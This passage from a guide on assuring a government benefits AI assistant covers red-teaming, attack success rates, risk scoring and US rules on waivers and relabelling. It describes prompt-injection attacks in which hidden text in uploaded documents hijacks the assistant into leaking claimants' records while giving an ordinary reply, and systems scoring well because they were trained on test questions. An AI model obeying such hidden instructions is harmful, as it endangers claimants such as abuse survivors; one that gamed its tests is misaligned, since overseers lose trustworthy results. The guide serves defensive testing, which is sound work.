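Whether the 2.0 per cent figure for 15 attempts meets the assistant's limit of 0.2 per cent depends on what counts as an attempt. If the 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the rate would be about 0.13 per cent per attempt, which is within the limit. If the department treats a persistent attacker as a single attempt, the rate is 2.0 per cent, ten times the limit. The criterion for the benefits assistant counts each document separately, so testers have to score it that way. They can't compare their result with a published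 figure until they know how attempts were counted for that figure.

Clean test results also tend not to last. According to Dziemian and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences whose developers had reported no successful attacks. More recently, PromptArmor, which sells AI security, has said that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a model from October 2026. PromptArmor has an obvious interest in saying so, but if the claim is right, a department that tested Gemini 4 Carbon with any other known benchmark would have recorded no successful attacks.

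### Bringing in independent attackers

The department's criterion for adaptive attacks calls for three independent teams, each with a week to try to extract another person's details. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse wasn't true. The teams should therefore begin with techniques that have beaten robust models and adapt them to tenancy agreements and payslips.

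Effective attack techniques can be hard to get. Gray Swan published 95 of the competition's attacks, all of which had worked on the openly available model Qwen but then failed against every closed model. A supplier of one of those closed models could therefore run the whole public set and truthfully report that no attack succeeded. Gray Swan gave the complete data to the British and American government institutes, and on request it offers tests using a collection of 2,679 attacks. A department should request those tests or seek the institutes' help.

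The number of attacks can also mislead. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated. The Gray Swan competition removed only exact duplicates, so two attacks that differed by a comma counted as two. Testers of the benefits assistant should group their documents by technique and report how many techniques they tried, alongside the total number of documents.

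Skilled testers are worth paying for. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a week of testing by an inexperienced team may reflect the team's ability more than the assistant's security. Finding a good team may take time, because Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) conclude in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that various factors limit both the supply of and the demand for services that check AI systems. In the meantime, a department can run AgentDojo itself with Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, using the version described on Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page. This is a reasonable first check because it measures both whether an agent resists attack and whether it still does its job, but AgentDojo's own attacks scored only 11 per cent in CAISI's experiment.

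The teams should know how the assistant's defences work, because a determined attacker may find out. They should be able to hold long conversations with it, which the competition didn't allow. They also need access to the database logs, because a hijacked assistant can retrieve a record and then give an ordinary answer about payment dates. Someone who read only the reply would score that as a pass.

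Gray Swan's competition had run six rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also started a three-week public contest in which people attack finished products, including both the model and the software around it. These products are closer to what a department has to test than a model alone.

### Classifying the failures

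Testers need to sort the failures they find, first by who would have been harmed and how badly. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, so the average of 57 per cent across them is a poor measure of the danger. The department should likewise count the leaks and record how serious each one was.

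Then testers look for the cause, because it determines who has to act:

- If the lookup returned a field outside the approved list, the database manager has a permission to correct.
- If the lookup worked properly but the model followed hidden text, the weakness is in the model's behaviour, and nobody may be able to remove it completely.
- If the assistant faithfully repeated a guidance page that was out of date, the owner of that page is responsible, and the model did what it should.

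Testers should also rerun each failed test several times and note whether the monitoring detected the failure. A leak that happens only once in 50 runs still matters, because an attacker can upload the same document 50 times.

Sometimes the test is at fault. CAISI's staff had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios, and the benefits assistant's testers will make mistakes too, such as putting the wrong deadline for a sample letter in the answer key. In practice people look much harder for mistakes in the trials that failed, so the testers can throw out a faulty trial only if they apply the same rule to passes and failures and someone outside the project team agrees.

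The testing stage usually ends with a recommendation to proceed, proceed with conditions, or go back and rework the system. Under the framework, teams should either resolve ethical or safety problems or have the governance board explicitly accept them. A missed threshold still counts as missed when the recommendation is to proceed with conditions, and the results in the test report should show this plainly.

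### When the supplier keeps the model closed

The department can't inspect the benefits assistant's model because the supplier keeps its code, data and internal workings private. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 requires American agencies without that access to test in another way, such as by querying the service and observing its outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

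Querying is the better choice for the assistant because the department's testers choose the documents, watch what happens and score the replies themselves. If the vendor runs the evaluation, it sees the questions and scores its own system. That may still be the only way to test something the department can't run. In that case, the department should send the vendor only part of its test set and not reuse that part in later tests.

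The department should follow the memorandum's advice to check for overfitting, which here means that the system scores well because it was trained on the test questions. One way to check is to write new questions of the same difficulty after the supplier has delivered the system. If the system scores 97 per cent on the old questions and 85 per cent on the new ones, it probably did better on the old ones because it had seen them in training.

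EN 304 223 requires evaluations to be re-run on a released model, which also helps a department check the supplier's reported results. Suppose the supplier reports one successful attack in 1,000 and the department, using the same documents, finds 20 in 1,000. The supplier may have reported its results honestly but tested a different version, switched on a filter that the department doesn't have, or counted only complete addresses as leaks. The department needs to find the cause of the difference before it relies on anything else in the supplier's report.

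### What suppliers can prove

Departments should still ask suppliers for evidence, because suppliers know things about a system that querying it won't reveal. CETaS designed a "system card" for this purpose, a template that the supplier and the buyer fill in together. It has sections for a summary, the system's purpose and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for later review. CETaS wrote it for British national security bodies, but a benefits department could use most of it.

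For performance, suppliers provide results relevant to the intended use and explain why they chose each measure. They also show how the system performs on inputs unlike its training data and how often incidents occur in live use. For security, they can supply red-teaming reports, data storage plans, details of the remaining risks, and evidence that they follow recognised standards. The person who assembles the card shouldn't also assess it.

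CETaS expects that most buyers will still need their own performance tests, because a supplier can't fully reproduce the setting in which the buyer will use the system. Its interviews also suggest that suppliers' security evidence may be thinner than their other evidence. One government expert hoped that most companies were good at other kinds of testing but thought they might be missing "this security stuff". Those interviews date from 2023. The large AI developers now publish much more about prompt injection, but smaller suppliers that build products on their models may not.

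The table sets out how far each kind of evidence goes for the benefits assistant.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The supplier has an organised way of managing AI risks | How often a doctored tenancy agreement succeeds |
| Red-teaming report | What particular testers found in a particular version | Whether the assistant has the same version, tools and filters |
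| Benchmark score | How the model compares with others on a shared test | Whether the result holds for benefits questions |
| Incident rate in live use | How often other customers reported trouble | How much trouble those customers failed to notice |
| List of remaining risks | Which weaknesses the supplier knows about | Whether the department's controls cover them |

A supplier's report is more believable when it discloses weaknesses in its own testing. Anthropic states that it ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself. It classified the result on whether the model could run a large manipulation campaign as inconclusive, partly because the model scored near the top of what the test could measure. It also warns that some scores for older models differ from those in earlier reports because it has updated the tests. An apparent improvement from one report to the next could therefore come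 from a change in the test.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary of the CETaS work, acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to share all the relevant information with a government customer. Contracts can require disclosure, and the department is best placed to ask for this before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale. If the supplier refuses, the department has to fill the gaps as well as it can and decide whether it can accept what it still doesn't know.

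### Signs of a weak test

An official who receives a test report, whether from a supplier or the department's own team, should check it for the following faults. Any one of them may mean that the criterion is still untested, even if the score is good.

- The version is wrong or missing. A report on "the latest model" could describe one that the supplier has since replaced, or one with a fallback that the department won't have.
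- The testers switched the tools off. Without the record lookup, the benefits assistant has no addresses to leak and will pass any test for leaks.
- Every attack came from a published list. The report should say who wrote new attacks for this system and how long they had.
- The attacks are numerous but alike. If 1,500 documents share a few templates, the total exaggerates the evidence.
- The testers read only the replies. They could have missed records that the assistant retrieved without mentioning them.
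- Failures disappeared after the fact. The number of attacks in the results should match the number in the test plan, with a reason for every trial that someone removed. If testers ran 1,503 attacks and the report covers 1,500 with no successes, the first thing to ask about is the other three.

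## Working out how an unmet criterion changes risk exposure

Suppose that, in a fair test, 60 of 1,500 documents containing hidden instructions made the benefits assistant expose another person's details. That attack success rate of 4 per cent is twenty times the department's limit of 0.2 per cent, so the criterion requires uploads to stay switched off for now. But an official can't tell from this ratio how much harm to expect if the department switched them on.

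### What a failed criterion changes

Some failures make harm more likely. The 60 leaks, for example, show that each attack is more likely to work than the department had planned for. Other failures make the harm worse when it happens. If the record lookup returns bank details that no question requires, each successful attack gives the attacker more data, even though attacks don't succeed more often.

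A failure can also leave the department less certain about its risk. If the alert for unusual lookups doesn't work, a year without reported leaks may mean only that any leaks went unnoticed.

The type of failure affects which control will help. A filter on uploads makes a leak less likely but no less serious. Narrower permissions limit the damage from a leak, even if attacks succeed just as often. Repairing the alert won't prevent the first leak, but it could shorten it and show how often leaks occur.

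### The UK scoring scales

Under the UK Government toolkit, a team scores a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiplies the two to get a risk score between 1 and 25. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the toolkit's measures of impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss | Operational downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: below 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
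| 2 | Unlikely: 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | 1 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Possible: 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | 4 to 8 hours |
| 4 | Likely: 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | 8 to 24 hours |
| 5 | Almost certain: above 80% | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

The toolkit has similar scales for effects on staff, service users and reputation. When a risk has several outcomes, the team can either take a weighted average of the scores or use the highest one. Suppose a leak scores 4 for money, 3 for reputation and 5 for harm to a claimant. Its impact is 4 with equal weights and 5 if the team uses the highest score. The highest score is safer here, because a modest effect on reputation shouldn't lower the rating for a leak that seriously harms someone.

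The choice of period also affects the score. Over one year, the period the benefits department uses, an attack success rate of 0.2 per cent would give a 3.9 per cent chance of a leak and a likelihood score of 1. Over five years, the same rate would give an 18 per cent chance and a score of 2.

### Scoring the benefits assistant

The department in this example allows a risk score of up to 6. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, the figure it used to derive the 0.2 per cent limit. It also assumes that a leak through the record lookup would cost £500,000 in investigation, compensation and repairs, which gives an impact score of 4.

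If the assistant had met its criterion, the yearly chance of a leak would have been at most 3.9 per cent, for a risk score of 4. At the 4 per cent rate that testers found, the calculation is:

1 − (1 − 0.04)^20 ≈ 0.56, or 56 per cent

This gives a likelihood of 4 and a risk score of 16, far above the limit.

The project team then adds an input filter that removes text invisible to human readers. In a new test, 15 of 1,500 documents (1 per cent) succeed. The yearly chance falls to 18 per cent and the score to 8, which is still too high.

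Next, the team removes the record lookup. A hidden instruction can no longer reach the claims database, but it could still make the assistant state a false deadline or repeat private details from the uploaded document. The department estimates that such an incident would cost £30,000, so impact falls to 2 and the score to 4.

The table also gives the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a leak or other successful attack multiplied by its assumed cost.

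| Situation | Attack success rate | Yearly chance | Likelihood × impact | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | 0.2% | 3.9% | 1 × 4 | 4 | £20,000 |
| First test | 4% | 56% | 4 × 4 | 16 | £279,000 |
| Input filter added | 1% | 18% | 2 × 4 | 8 | £91,000 |
| Filter added, lookup removed | 1% | 18% | 2 × 2 | 4 | £5,500 |
| Filter added, lookup removed, upper bound used | 1.54% | 27% | 3 × 2 | 6 | £8,000 |

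The last row accounts for sampling error. The test recorded 15 successes in 1,500 attempts (1 per cent), but at the 95 per cent confidence level the true rate could be as high as about 1.54 per cent. That rate would raise the likelihood from 2 to 3 and put the assistant exactly on the limit.

The department should use the upper bound throughout, because the 0.2 per cent in the first row is already an upper bound. The assistant with the filter and the lookup would then score 12 instead of 8. The first test's score would stay at 16, because its yearly chance would rise only to about 64 per cent.

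These figures count the loss once for any year with at least one successful attack, however many succeed. If each leak cost £500,000, the 4 per cent rate would mean an average of 0.8 leaks a year and an expected annual loss of £400,000.

The figures for the assistant without the lookup are also provisional, because testers measured the 1 per cent rate with the lookup in place. They have to test this version before anyone relies on its score. They should also rerun the test with poor scans, since the new filter may reject genuine letters.

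### When nobody has tested a criterion

If a criterion hasn't been tested, the department doesn't know whether the system meets it. The department shouldn't record it as met, even if a launch is close and there are no known problems. The toolkit has no rule for scoring untested criteria, so the department needs its own.

When a criterion has not been tested, a reasonable rule is to mark it "untested", estimate the range of possible results, and use the worst plausible figure until it is tested. This follows the Australian practice of choosing the higher rating when officers are uncertain.

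If the department had never tested uploads, it could have based a first estimate on Gray Swan's public competition, where attack success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across 13 models. With 20 attempts a year, those rates give a 10 to 83 per cent chance of a leak each year and a risk score between 8 and 20. This estimate is rough because the competition's conditions differed from the assistant's in several ways. Still, even the best model's rate would put the assistant over its limit of 6, and the department couldn't justify a launch on the grounds that no test had failed.

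A short test leaves some of the same uncertainty. If testers had tried only 100 documents and none had succeeded, the upper bound would be about 3 per cent. The yearly chance could then be as high as 46 per cent and the score 12. Another 1,400 trials with no successes would lower the score to 4 without any change to the assistant, because part of the original exposure came from the department's uncertainty about how often such documents succeed.

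### Failures that combine

Scoring each weakness separately in a risk register can hide the most serious risk. Suppose the department records the weak input filter and the lookup's wide permissions as separate risks. The person scoring the filter assumes that the permissions are narrow, so hidden instructions can do little damage, and scores it 2 for likelihood and 2 for impact. The person scoring the permissions assumes that the filter works, so misuse is rare, and scores them 1 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives each risk a score of 4, so both pass.

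The filter lets a malicious instruction through, and the lookup gives the attacker access to data. Multiplying the filter's likelihood of 2 by the permissions' impact of 4 gives a combined risk of 8. Adding the two original scores would also give 8, but only by coincidence. The team has to score the whole sequence of events, from the upload to the leaked address.

Controls can also miss the same attacks. The filter cut the attack success rate by three-quarters, from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. Suppose the team adds a check on the assistant's replies that also cuts the rate by three-quarters when tested alone. If the two controls fail independently, 0.25 per cent of attacks will still succeed, the yearly chance will be 4.9 per cent, and the risk score will be 4. But if both miss the same documents, such as those with instructions in a language neither handles well, the rate will stay at 1 per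 cent and the score at 8. The team can find out which is true only by testing with both controls switched on.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to consider risk from both component-driven and system-driven perspectives. The workbook from PRA for AI, a risk assessment framework, includes a step for analysing how risks interact and spread. A small department could do much the same on paper by identifying which other control each failed or untested criterion relied on.

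### The case against multiplying scores

Risk matrices, which are grids that combine likelihood and impact, have had serious critics for years. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. They can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

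The benefits assistant's results include a tie of this kind. It scores 4 if it meets its criterion with the lookup, and also 4 with the filter and no lookup, but the expected loss is £20,000 in the first case and £5,500 in the second.

A small change in an estimate can also push a risk into a higher band. With the filter and the lookup in place, the yearly chance of a leak is 18 per cent. If the department expected 23 attempts a year instead of 20, the chance would be 21 per cent and the score would rise from 8 to 12.

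*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults, the most basic of which is multiplying the scores. Scores from 1 to 5 are ranks that show which risk is larger but not by how much, so their product has no definite meaning. On the UK scale, the financial bands grow four- or fivefold at each step, yet moving from an impact of 4 to 5 raises the risk score by only a quarter.

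As a result, a small risk can outrank a much larger one. For example, an 85 per cent chance of a two-hour outage that costs the department £15,000 in overtime would score 10 (likelihood 5, impact 2), though the expected loss is under £13,000. The leak risk with the filter added scores 8, but its expected loss is £91,000. An official who worked down the list by score would deal with the outage first.

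A limit of 6 has a worse flaw, because any risk with a yearly chance below 5 per cent will pass, however severe the harm would be. Such a risk has a likelihood of 1, so its score can never exceed 5.

The scores also look more certain than they are. If the number of attempts a year could be anywhere from 5 to 100, a 1 per cent success rate gives a yearly chance of at least one success of between 5 and 63 per cent. The matrix shows this as a single score of 8, although the evidence supports anything from 4 to 16.

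Bands differ even within the British government. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* for the National Risk Register, which covers threats to the whole country, a likelihood of 3 means 1 to 5 per cent and anything above 25 per cent is a 5. The assistant's likelihood scores of 1, 2 and 4 would become 3, 4 and 5 on that scale, so an outside reader can't interpret a score without knowing which scale it uses.

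### Why people still use them

The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* tells public bodies to use quantitative methods if they have approved ones. Otherwise, it recommends matrices as a good way for people to analyse the risks to an information system, provided the categories are defined. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is plausible for the benefits assistant. If an engineer scores a leak as 2 and a benefits adviser scores it as 5, discussing the difference will probably show that only the adviser had thought about claimants in hiding. But Talbot accepts that a matrix can mislead when the people using it are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda.

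The evidence on whether matrices help people understand risk is mixed. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people. Those who read a paragraph of text generally did worse than those who saw at least one of the matrix designs, but the differences were very small. A Winton Centre leaflet on the research reports that members of the public got only 7 of 18 comparisons right with an ordinary matrix. It also reports a bias towards moving risks across a colour boundary, which was strongest among highly numerate people. This bias could lead a department to pay for a small change that moves a risk from amber to green while neglecting a larger reduction in a risk that would stay red.

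Better labels helped much more. People compared risks considerably better when Sutherland and colleagues numbered the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 to match a scale on which each level was five times the last. The UK impact scale grows at a similar pace, so similar labels might help there too. The participants were members of the public, though, and experienced risk managers might respond differently.

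In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) offer a more thorough fix, designed for weather warnings. Forecasters consider "at least moderate", "at least severe" and "extreme" rain and estimate the chance of each, instead of choosing one severity. Each estimate falls in a cell of the matrix, and the warning takes the highest level among those cells.

The method would work for financial losses too. Suppose a leak has a 4 per cent yearly chance of causing a moderate loss, 4 per cent of a major one and 4 per cent of a catastrophic one. Scored separately, these come to 3, 4 and 5, all within the department's limit. But the chance of a major or worse loss is 8 per cent, which scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Multiplying these gives 8, so the risk fails. Multiplication is still a crude way to score risk, but a risk can no longer pass just because it was split into smaller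 ones.

A matrix therefore seems good enough to sort a long list of risks and find those that need attention, but it shouldn't settle close cases, such as whether the assistant is a 6 or an 8. According to a Wolters Kluwer article, time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent checking that the critical controls work. For the assistant, an afternoon testing the lookup's permissions would probably achieve more than another scoring meeting.

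### Estimating losses as ranges

The main alternative to scoring is to estimate the quantities directly. Slides from Actica Consulting's *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* replace the likelihood score with an estimate of the event's probability in a given period, and the impact score with a range that the team is 90 per cent sure will contain the loss.

Suppose the team thinks a leak through the lookup would cost between £100,000 and £2 million. A computer can then simulate 10,000 possible years, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In each simulated year it decides at random whether a leak occurs, using the 18 per cent chance, and if so draws a cost from the range. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, in which most are moderate and a few are very large, the results would be roughly:

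| Loss in a year | Chance with no filter | Chance with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Any leak | 56% | 18% |
| More than £200,000 | 45% | 15% |
| More than £1 million | 11% | 3.4% |

A graph of such figures is called a loss exceedance curve. The board can compare it with the risk it is willing to accept, for instance no more than a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing over £1 million. The filtered assistant fails that test, and the board can see by how much. The estimate of expected loss with the filter also rises, from £91,000 to about £123,000, because the single figure of £500,000 left out the rare, very expensive leaks.

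American guidance is moving in this direction. NIST published *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) in December 2025. The FAIR Institute promotes quantification, so it is unsurprising that its response to drafts in the series, *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, welcomed their references to Monte Carlo simulation and to estimates with a low, a likely and a high value.

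The range is arguably a guess as well. According to the UK Government's *Analysis of the full cost of cyber security breaches*, the true cost of a breach tends to differ from an organisation's first estimate. Krisper concedes that a quantitative model can also leave out an important factor without anyone noticing. But a range shows how uncertain the estimate is, and a reader who thinks £2 million is too low can change it and run the simulation again. The department could keep the UK scores for its register and use ranges for the few risks near or above the limit.

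### Harms that money does not capture

The assistant's impact score of 4 is based on what a leak would cost the department, and doesn't include the harm to a woman whose violent former partner learns where she lives. For effects that a team can't quantify, such as lost public trust, the UK Government advises consulting stakeholders and experts and agreeing a sensible score. The department should consult people who work with survivors of domestic abuse, because they will know better than its engineers how an attacker could use a postcode.

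The published scales can understate such harms even where they use numbers. In the UK table, a cost to citizens of less than £1,000 is "negligible", but a claimant with no savings who lost £900 might be unable to pay the rent. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes its levels in words, and its privacy scale depends heavily on how many people are affected. An isolated exposure of limited sensitive data about a small group is "minor", even though that could include a leaked address that leads to someone being killed.

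The same Australian table has a separate row for harm to individuals, and the department should likewise score physical danger separately. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the National Risk Register is a precedent for looking beyond totals, since one of its expert groups considered disproportionate effects on vulnerable people.

If the department scores physical danger as 5 for impact, the risk score of the filtered assistant with its lookup rises from 8 to 10. But an assistant that met the 0.2 per cent criterion would score 5 and pass, even though the chance of a leak would be close to 4 per cent a year. The board therefore needs a separate limit on the likelihood of this harm. If it set the limit for leaking a hidden address at one in 1,000 a year, and there were 20 attempts a year, each attempt could have at most a 0.005 per cent chance of success. Showing that would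 take about 60,000 trials without a leak. The department is unlikely to run such a test, but it can use conventional code to keep those addresses out of the lookup.

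## Deciding whether to fix, restrict, accept or stop

With the input filter on and the record lookup connected, the benefits assistant exceeds the department's risk limit and still misses its 0.2 per cent criterion for hidden instructions. The department can fix and retest the assistant, restrict what it does, add a compensating control (one that lowers the risk in another way), transfer part of the risk, accept the risk, or stop.

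The UK Government toolkit sorts responses into four categories:

- Avoidance removes the exposure, and usually suits a risk whose impact and cost of mitigation are both too high.
- Limitation keeps the risk within an acceptable range.
- Transference shifts some liability or responsibility to a third party better placed to manage it.
- Acceptance means taking no further action, and is appropriate when the risk is within the organisation's tolerance.

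Repairs, narrower uses and compensating controls are mostly forms of limitation, so that one word covers most of the practical work.

The toolkit's examples offer little help with security. Only one of its 39 suggested treatments is listed under security, and it consists of "robust models, differential privacy, authentication and throttling". Differential privacy adds statistical noise to protect people in training data, but the assistant's model doesn't learn from claim records. Authentication doesn't help when an innocent claimant signs in and uploads a landlord's doctored agreement. Throttling, which limits how many requests a user can make, would at least slow an attacker who keeps rewording the same document. Independent red-teaming and a narrow scope would help more, but the toolkit lists them under the headings of poor accuracy and failure to deliver benefits, where a security team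 might not look.

### What favours each response

Repair makes most sense when testers know the cause of a failure and someone can remove it. An engineer can correct an overly broad permission in an afternoon and check the result. Hidden instructions are harder to deal with, because no known fix stops them all. A repair may also work only on the test cases. If engineers block only the 15 documents that got past the filter, the next score will improve even if a slightly different document would still get through, so the retest needs new documents.

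Narrowing the use works well when one feature causes most of the harm and the rest is useful without it, as with the record lookup. The department has to close the assistant's database account, because a hidden instruction could override an instruction in the prompt not to use it. Claimants who want to know their payment date then have to go back to the telephone queue. Restrictions also tend to be loosened over time. A manager under pressure to cut calls might restore the lookup a few months later as a minor update, so restoring it should need the same approval as a launch.

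A compensating control is useful when nobody can remove the weakness. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant state a false appeal deadline. The web page could ask the claimant to type in the date printed on the decision letter, calculate the deadline with ordinary code that the hidden instruction can't affect, and send the claimant to an adviser if the assistant gives a different date. The usual mistake is to count such a control as protection before anyone has tested it.

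Transferring a risk to the supplier is reasonable where the supplier can manage it better, as with the security of its own servers. A contract can also make the supplier pay for a leak it causes, but that does not reduce the danger to a woman whose address has leaked.

Accepting a risk makes sense when it is small and reducing it would cost more than the reduction is worth. An official shouldn't accept a risk that is over the limit. The assistant with its filter and lookup scores 12 against a limit of 6, so the official in charge of the project shouldn't be able to accept that risk. The board would first have to raise the limit and justify the new limit.

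Stopping is right when no version of the system is both safe enough and useful enough. The sunk cost fallacy can lead an organisation to stop too late. Stopping too early also harms people, in this case claimants who can't get through on the telephone.

Whichever option the department chooses, it needs a plan for responding to a successful attack. The toolkit describes a clear response plan as important but often overlooked.

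### Whether a warning or a human reviewer is enough

The cheapest response is a notice telling claimants that the assistant can make mistakes. Two of the toolkit's three examples of transference likewise make users responsible for checking the AI's output.

Relying on claimants to notice problems fails for hidden instructions, which they can't see, and works little better for wrong deadlines, because most people who ask about a deadline don't know it. New York City's chatbot still gave inconsistent answers after the city added disclaimers.

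A warning can help if readers can act on it, for example by comparing the assistant's date with the one on page one of the letter. The department could measure the effect by showing 200 volunteers the warning with an invented letter and a wrong answer. If 60 of them notice the error, the department can claim that the warning catches 30 per cent of such errors, but no more.

A human reviewer can be a much stronger control, provided the review is real. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), gives a useful test, which is whether the official's own judgement of the underlying documents justifies the decision. If officials approve AI outputs without looking at those documents, the review is only nominal. By this standard, a reviewer who sees the assistant's reply but not the claimant's letter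 isn't a control on wrong deadlines.

Checking every answer would also be expensive. If the assistant answered 10,000 questions a day and each check took one minute, the department would need about 22 full-time reviewers. Checking only the answers about appeals would be more realistic, since 300 a day at five minutes each would take three or four reviewers.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an event in October 2026 that government no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously, and would let them run alone only in an agency with strong risk management and well-protected networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in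 the loop.

A department can't count on reviewers it has no money to employ, although a staff shortage doesn't show that they are unnecessary. Rojas's emphasis on minimal privileges fits the benefits assistant well, because a reviewer who spots a leaked address after the reply has gone out is too late to prevent the leak.

### The American rules for accepting, waiving and stopping

American agencies have less freedom with high-impact AI. Under memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review its impact assessment and identify any concerns or gaps. The agency must include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and show them to the official accepting the risk, who then signs.

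The reviewer can't block a launch, and the memorandum doesn't require the official to resolve the reviewer's comments. Still, an official who signs off despite a written objection can't later claim not to have known about it. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, points out that under the previous administration's rules, the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board was responsible for this review. Now any uninvolved colleague can do it, and a junior one may hesitate to criticise a project that senior managers want.

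OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and encourages agencies to pick people accountable for the mission's outcome. For the benefits assistant, that suggests the head of the benefits service, who would have to deal with the claimants it misled.

If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. The practices are mostly steps for the agency to carry out, so an assistant that failed its 0.2 per cent criterion could still comply if the agency had tested it, assessed it and completed the other steps. A looser rule about performing "at an appropriate level" covers poor results, but an agency must stop using high-impact AI if it can't properly mitigate the risk.

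The exemption for small, short pilots also requires the agency to track each certification centrally and, where possible, to give people enough notice to make an informed choice about taking part. But OMB doesn't say how small or short a pilot must be, so a pilot can grow into a full service unless someone sets an end date and a cap on users at the start.

A waiver excuses an agency from one or more practices for a particular system. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, after consulting other relevant officials, and the officer can't delegate the decision. Based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, the officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. An agency might argue that switching off a flood-warning tool until a review was finished would endanger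 more people than leaving it on.

The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary and the justification. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set a deadline of 3 April 2026 for these summaries. An agency that withholds a use from the public must still publish how many practices it has waived.

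The officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and these duties can conflict. Langevin adds that some chief AI officers also have unrelated duties and little support.

A waiver wouldn't help with the benefits assistant's failed criterion, because M-25-21 sets no limit on successful attacks, so there is no requirement to waive. An official would have to sign an acceptance of that risk.

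### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact systems or stop using any that lacked them. The rule covered a small part of agencies' AI use. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 reported uses across 56 agencies, about twice as many as in 2024.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their answers with their published inventories. The table shows some of the results.

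| Agency | What it did or reported | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Nothing in the required fields |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Nothing reported |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails | Independent review not completed, monitoring still in development |
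| State | Retired one high-impact use | No information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact | No reply to questions |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no update | Any public sign of compliance |

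Veterans Affairs offers the best evidence that the deadline had an effect, since it changed the status of four systems and documented safeguards for many more. But a completed field shows only that an agency reported a test. The field for the benefits assistant would be filled whether the test used 20 documents or 1,500. NASA's entry is harder to defend because a strict reading of M-25-21 would have required the agency to stop using the system unless it had waived the independent review.

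The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) page lists a first release in February and revised files dated 7 April and 4 May.

Waivers were very rare. The Department of Energy reported one, which waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from document searches. The department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, though, and such tools do not need a waiver.

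Agencies may have had little need for waivers, and the Department of Labor had said in advance that it expected none. But relabelling a system as not high-impact is also easier than getting a waiver. It requires written notice to the chief AI officer and a public summary, while a waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification every year. Relabelling also exempts the system from all the required practices, whereas a waiver may exempt it from only one.

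### Correction or a way round the rule

Several agencies removed the high-impact label from systems around the deadline. Some of those changes were probably right. The Department of Energy removed it from Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which are general office products. If staff used them to draft emails and summarise meetings, the outputs were unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights.

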